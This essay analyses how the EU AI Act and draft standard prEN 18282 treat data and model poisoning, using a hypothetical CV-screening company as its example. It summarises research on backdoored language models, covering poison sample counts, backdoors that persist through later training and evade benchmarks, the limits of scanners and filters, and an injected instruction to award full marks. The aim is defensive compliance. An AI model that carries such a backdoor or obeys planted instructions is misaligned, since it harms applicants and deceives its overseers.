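In the Act, data poisoning means manipulating the training data set. The draft's definition also includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference is when a trained model produces outputs, and retrieval is looking up documents to help it do so. Suppose the screener consults a database of professional certificates each time it scores a CV. Someone who edits the database to describe a worthless certificate as a rare distinction changes the scores without touching the training data. This is data poisoning under the draft, but under the Act it would have to count as a deceptive input or fall under the general duty of resilience.

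The broader definition is practical because the company has to protect both stores of data, and many of the same checks work for both. But it overlaps with the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the system will later process. If the edited entry contains a hidden instruction to give every holder full marks, it fits both definitions. The draft covers threats to generative AI models separately, in clause 10.6, and the provider will need to know which clause applies because the measures and tests may differ.

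The draft standard broadens the definition of model poisoning even further, to cover the intentional manipulation of "model parameters, model architectures, training processes, or pre-trained components", whereas the Act mentions only pre-trained components used in training. The broader definition includes all three situations that the Act's wording seemed to miss, including an intruder's edits to the finished weights.

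A standard cannot widen the law, so a provider that leaves out these extra cases doesn't by itself breach the Act's requirement to address the attacks it names, although the general duty still applies. The draft is also inconsistent, because its scope clause copies the Act's narrow descriptions of both kinds of poisoning, while the broad ones appear a few pages later.

The draft also defines "model flaw", which the Act does not, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that is exploited to compromise the system. A note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks. Together, the definition and the note leave it unclear whether a weakness not yet exploited counts, which is the important case for a company deciding what to fix before release.

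### Tests and acceptance criteria

Clause 11.4 is headed "Poisoning resistance testing" and clause 11.9 "Acceptance criteria". The CV company should be able to learn from them what to test and what result is good enough. According to the scope clause, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

The table of contents gives some reason to doubt that the criteria are precise. The poisoning test takes up less than a page, since it and the next clause, on adversarial testing, both begin on page 37. Adversarial testing has four subclauses, including one on how much the attacker knows, while poisoning has none. The acceptance criteria share page 39 with the start of four other headings, so they are probably only a few lines long. That is enough space to refer to thresholds that the provider sets for itself, or to require it to justify the remaining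 risk, but hardly enough to set pass marks for five types of attack on systems ranging from CV screeners to medical devices.

A committee may be unable to set pass marks that suit every product, because a 1% success rate for a backdoor might be tolerable in one and disastrous in another. But if each provider sets its own threshold, two companies could both follow the standard and end up with very different protection.

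The Commission's review, which uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, should bring this out. The Commission describes several of the criteria: a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and give an objectively verifiable result, and it should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. The draft's scope clause, which reproduces much of Article 15(5), and its widened definitions could both draw objections for repeating or interpreting the law, but the draft's acceptance criteria matter more.

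The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk may also cause trouble, because a note to it refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A backdoor that favours one certificate might keep better applicants out of work without harming the CV company. The Commission has already rejected an international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as support for Article 17, partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. prEN 18282 is in a better position because its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights and it includes the Act's definition of risk, but the note would still be worth removing.

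### What the draft leaves to others

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, excludes conventional cybersecurity, meaning protection that isn't specific to AI, though those requirements "remain applicable". This is awkward for poisoning, because the simplest way to plant false records may be to steal a database password. The draft covers checking the records for signs of tampering but not protecting the password. Article 15(5) covers both, so a provider that followed the draft perfectly would still need other evidence that it had met part of its duty.

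The introduction also covers cases where a defence doesn't exist yet or doesn't suit a given system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The CV company probably can't inspect the data used to train its downloaded language model, so it might rely on the checklist comparison instead.

Some flexibility of this kind seems unavoidable while the methods are immature, and according to the draft, no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. But the provider of a hiring system decides what is attainable, writes the justification and then assesses its own conformity. If using an alternative still counts as following the standard, the provider would get the presumption of conformity for a defence that nobody outside the company has examined. It may not count, because the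 principle appears in the introduction, which under the usual drafting rules contains no requirements. The answer depends largely on whether clause 10 repeats the principle.

### Other routes

A provider can also rely on a certificate. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system is presumed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law that set up EU-wide certification schemes. The scheme's reference must have been published in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers. The first scheme, EUCC, evaluates products such as chips and smart cards against long-established general security criteria. A certificate for the hardware that runs the screener would provide no evidence about the ten million application records. To help a provider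 show protection against poisoning, a scheme would have to examine training data and the origin of models.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, offers a broader route. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems. The Digital Omnibus wrote this route into the AI Act, as its recital 19 explains, and the conditions are in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

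- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements too; and
- the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The essential requirements cover matters including access control, security updates and the integrity of the data a product processes, but they do not mention training data. The integrity requirement fits poorly if somebody corrupts the CV company's records on its own servers before the screener exists as a product. The downloaded base model is easier to cover, because manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free and open-source ones.

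The last condition closes most of the gap, because a company cannot demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires while ignoring an attack that Article 15 names. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning. A company that takes this route therefore avoids a second set of procedures but still has to produce evidence about poisoning, and the Cyber Resilience Act contains no test that would supply it.

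Some providers cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices or many services that run entirely online. The CV company could use the route for software that employers install, but perhaps not for a version they reach through a website. Standards supporting the Act are also late. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

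For installed software, the two laws could eventually complement each other quite well. Standards under the Cyber Resilience Act would cover the stolen password, and prEN 18282 would cover the false records an attacker plants with it.

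## Can present methods show that a system resists poisoning?

The CV company can more easily show that it followed a procedure than that the procedure works. To judge whether its defences are appropriate, it needs to know roughly how much poisoned data an attack takes and how much of that data the defences would stop. Researchers have measured both, though mostly on models and data quite unlike a CV screener's.

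### How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training, or pretraining (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Into the training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

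With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every model size, and with 250 it worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

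The team's fine-tuning experiment is closer to the CV screener's situation. They trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the same is true of the CV screener, the company can't count on its ten million records to dilute a few hundred false ones. But ten million is a hundred times more than the team tested, and favouring certain job applicants is a different behaviour from complying with harmful requests.

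Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pretraining result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives clean training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then put each through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. After all three stages, a trigger that looked like ordinary text set off the malicious command in the largest model (4 billion weights) at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 92.0%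 after the first stage, so the other two did nothing to remove the backdoor. A rarer kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. A company that checks a base model's quality with such tests before downloading it therefore can't tell whether the model has a backdoor of this kind.

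However, 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500 in a single training run, the rarer trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. So nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can plant a harmful behaviour that lasts through later training. But the success rate rose with model size, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights.

### What can a random check find?

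Suppose that 250 of the company's ten million records are poisoned, and that reviewers read a random sample and recognise every poisoned record they see. With N records in total, k of them poisoned and n in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is very nearly:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For a sample of 10,000, this gives 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. To reach 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 120,000 records, which would take 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

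If reviewers find no poisoned records in a sample of 10,000, that is weak evidence that the dataset is clean. The company can say with 95% confidence only that the whole dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 poisoned records, twelve times the number in the example.

The assumption about reviewers is also generous, because a fabricated application that mentions an obscure certificate and ends in a job offer looks like any other successful application. If reviewers recognise only one poisoned record in ten, checking 10,000 records gives them about a 2.5% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires checking nearly 1.2 million. Even if they recognised every poisoned record in a sample of 120,000, they would find only three of the 250 on average, and the company would have to use those three to find the rest.

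### Records of origin and signatures

A record of origin shows which client uploaded an application, when, and who has changed it since. It is most useful after an attack, because a company that finds one false application can use the record to find everything else from the same account. It doesn't show that the application is genuine, because if a fraudster applied through a real client, the record will correctly name that client.

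A cryptographic signature works like a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can issue. If the developer of the base model signs the file, the company can tell whether somebody tampered with it after signing, for example by replacing it on a hosting site. But if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, the signature will still be valid. To learn about problems that arose before signing, the company depends on what the developer discloses about its data, which is why Hu and colleagues want the origin of pretraining data treated as part of an agent's security.

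### Filtering the data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much false text posted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. Standard filters let through 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments survived conversion from web page to plain text.

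The filters removed almost 95% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so they were screening out low-quality pages in general rather than detecting malicious ones. After all the steps, about 0.13% of attempted insertions would reach the final data. In a web-sized collection, that could still affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

Hu and colleagues point out that a filter must catch nearly all the poison, because a very small amount can be enough for an attack to succeed. If an attacker submits 5,000 false applications and the filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain. If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of honest applications, it throws out 100,000 of them, probably including many from people with unusual careers, and the screener learns less about such people.

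### Scanning the model

A scanner looks for a backdoor in the finished model. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. They found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, collects phrases that recur, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

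The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The method works best on fixed triggers with fixed responses. The CV company would have to adapt the last step, because a planted preference shows up as a higher score, not a repeated sentence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and should be one part of a broader defence.

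*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also tested the idea that poisoned models leak their triggers, and found that only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the planted backdoor. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because it used one sampling setting and the scanner tries 510. The trigger was also a way of writing about a subject rather than a fixed phrase. Still, the result suggests that the scanner's success depends heavily on the kind of backdoor.

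In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and tested whether a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about could find the trigger. The best method tried some 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list, which an ordinary defender can't count on doing. False hits were also common on some models. In one safety classifier, 97% of random strings changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking didn't distinguish it from other strings.

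Unlike these defenders, the CV company has the records it trained on. It can add each qualification in those records to a set of test CVs and see which raises the score most. Medical degrees will rank high for good reasons, but a recruiter could spot an obscure certificate among them. This search would miss a trigger planted in the base model that never occurs in the company's records. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger doesn't appear in the poisoned data.

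The rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for small add-on files that modify image generators. The scanner flagged 96.55% of the poisoned files and 10.95% of the clean ones. If one file in a thousand were poisoned, then among 10,000 files it would flag about ten poisoned ones and nearly 1,100 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

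Some tests are too narrow to support a general detection rate. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) evaluated a detector on 40 responses from a single model. A provider that quotes a detection rate in its documentation should also state which models, triggers and behaviours the test covered.

### Retraining

If the company finds the false records, it can delete them and retrain the screener from a trusted base model. This removes the effect of those records, but not of any the company missed.

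Further training on clean data, without going back to a trusted base, is less dependable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and found that ordinary instruction training left under 15% of the effect in their larger models, against about 40% in the smallest. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoors survived best in the largest model. The results may differ because a mild general preference fades differently from a command tied to a trigger. The company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on ten million records has cleaned the model it downloaded.

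*Backdoor Collapse* describes a more targeted method. It plants known backdoors in a suspect model, which draws the unknown ones towards them in the model's internal representations, and then trains the model to respond normally again. This cut the attacks' average success rate to 4.41% without any knowledge of their triggers. The researchers could measure that drop because they had set up the attacks themselves, but the company can't measure it for a backdoor it doesn't know about.

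### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) defines a classifier as robust on a given input if no attack within stated limits changes its answer. The limits cover how many training records the attacker may alter, how much each record's content and label may change, and how much the input itself may change.

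A simple voting scheme shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose the company trains many screeners, each on 10,000 records drawn at random, and has them vote on whether to shortlist a candidate. If 250 of the ten million records are poisoned, about 22% of the screeners will have trained on at least one, by the same formula as before. Even if the poison changed all of their votes, it would shift the result by at most about 22 percentage points. Any decision with more than about 72% of the vote would therefore have been the same without the poison.

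The guarantee holds, but it doesn't cover candidates with closer votes. If the attacker planted 2,500 records, about 92% of the screeners would have been trained on at least one, and the guarantee would cover no candidate. Each screener also learns from only a thousandth of the data, so it will probably be less accurate. All the screeners start from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once.

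Rose and Oprea's framework handles many more kinds of attack than this scheme, but it assumes that the attacker changes existing records and doesn't add new ones, such as fabricated applications. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers guarantees for ordinary training, with no voting or added noise, under explicit assumptions. Exact methods like this usually need a great deal of computation as the model grows, so they are unlikely to help with a large language model soon.

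### What could the company put on file?

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of required technical documentation into guiding questions for recruitment software. They divide screening into five stages: extracting information from the CV, encoding it as numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and the recruiter's final decision. Checking each stage in turn is a sensible way to collect evidence, because poisoning at an early stage may become visible only in the scores or the shortlist.

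Their example uses another firm's model without further training, so the CV company would have to add questions about its ten million records. They also warn that a provider may be unable to get the information it needs from the model's developer. The company should record in its file what it asked the developer and what it couldn't find out.

The table separates evidence that the company followed a process from evidence that the system resists poisoning. The entries are suggestions for this example.

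| Verb | Evidence of process | Evidence of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | checks on client accounts, signature check on the base model, the developer's answers about its data | share of marked false applications that testers get past the upload checks |
| Detect | sampling plan, review log, scanner report | share of planted false records found, and share of honest records wrongly flagged |
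| Respond | incident plan, name of the person on duty | time from a staged alarm to a halt in retraining |
| Resolve | log of deletions and retraining | effect of a test trigger before and after the clean-up |
| Control for | rule for sending doubtful scores to a recruiter | share of artificially raised scores that reach the shortlist unreviewed |

The process column is easier to fill, and it matches most of the high-risk requirements as Schnitzer and colleagues classified them. Process evidence is necessary because an authority can't assess a defence that nobody recorded. But a log of 120,000 reviewed applications isn't evidence that staff would have recognised a false one. The company can test this by mixing 200 invented applications into the queue. If staff pick out 20, their recognition rate is about one in ten, and the company can use that figure in the sampling calculation.

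The company can test the whole defence in a similar way, by planting harmless triggers in separate copies of the screener and counting how many its checks find. If the checks find all 20 of 20 triggers, the company can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 86%. To claim a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it would need to find all 59 of 59. Fine-tuning 59 copies on ten million records would be expensive, but smaller training sets might be enough, because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. The result applies only to triggers like the ones the company planted.

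### Does it matter that no one can prove a backdoor absent?

No test can cover every possible CV, so testing cannot rule out a trigger that nobody has thought of. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. If Article 15(5) required proof that a system has no backdoors, no provider could build a high-risk system on a language model.

But the law asks for appropriate measures and accepts some residual risk, so the objection doesn't show that the duty is impossible to meet.

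The residual risk is hard to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that one base model in a hundred contains a backdoor. A clean result from a scanner that performs as Microsoft's did would lower the chance to about one in 800 for the kind of backdoor it was built to find, but leave it at one in a hundred for a kind it can't detect. In practice, the company also doesn't know what share of base models contain a backdoor.

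The company can estimate the damage from poisoning much better than its probability. Similarly, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each of an agent's actions before it runs than to guarantee clean data. To test the CV screener, the company could give 1,000 weak applications the highest possible score in place of the model's, then count how many reach the shortlist without a recruiter looking at them. This imitates a successful backdoor, and nobody needs to know the trigger. The company should repeat the test with smaller score increases, because comparing the scores with a crude checklist is more likely to miss those.

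A backdoor that lowers scores is harder to contain, because recruiters rarely read the CVs the software has rejected. The company would have to send recruiters a sample of rejected applications as well.

If the system does badly on these tests, the company can't use the impossibility of proving that a system has no backdoor as a defence, because Article 9 still requires feasible design changes. For example, the company could limit how far the language model can move a candidate up or down the ranking, or have recruiters read every CV that the checklist rates highly.
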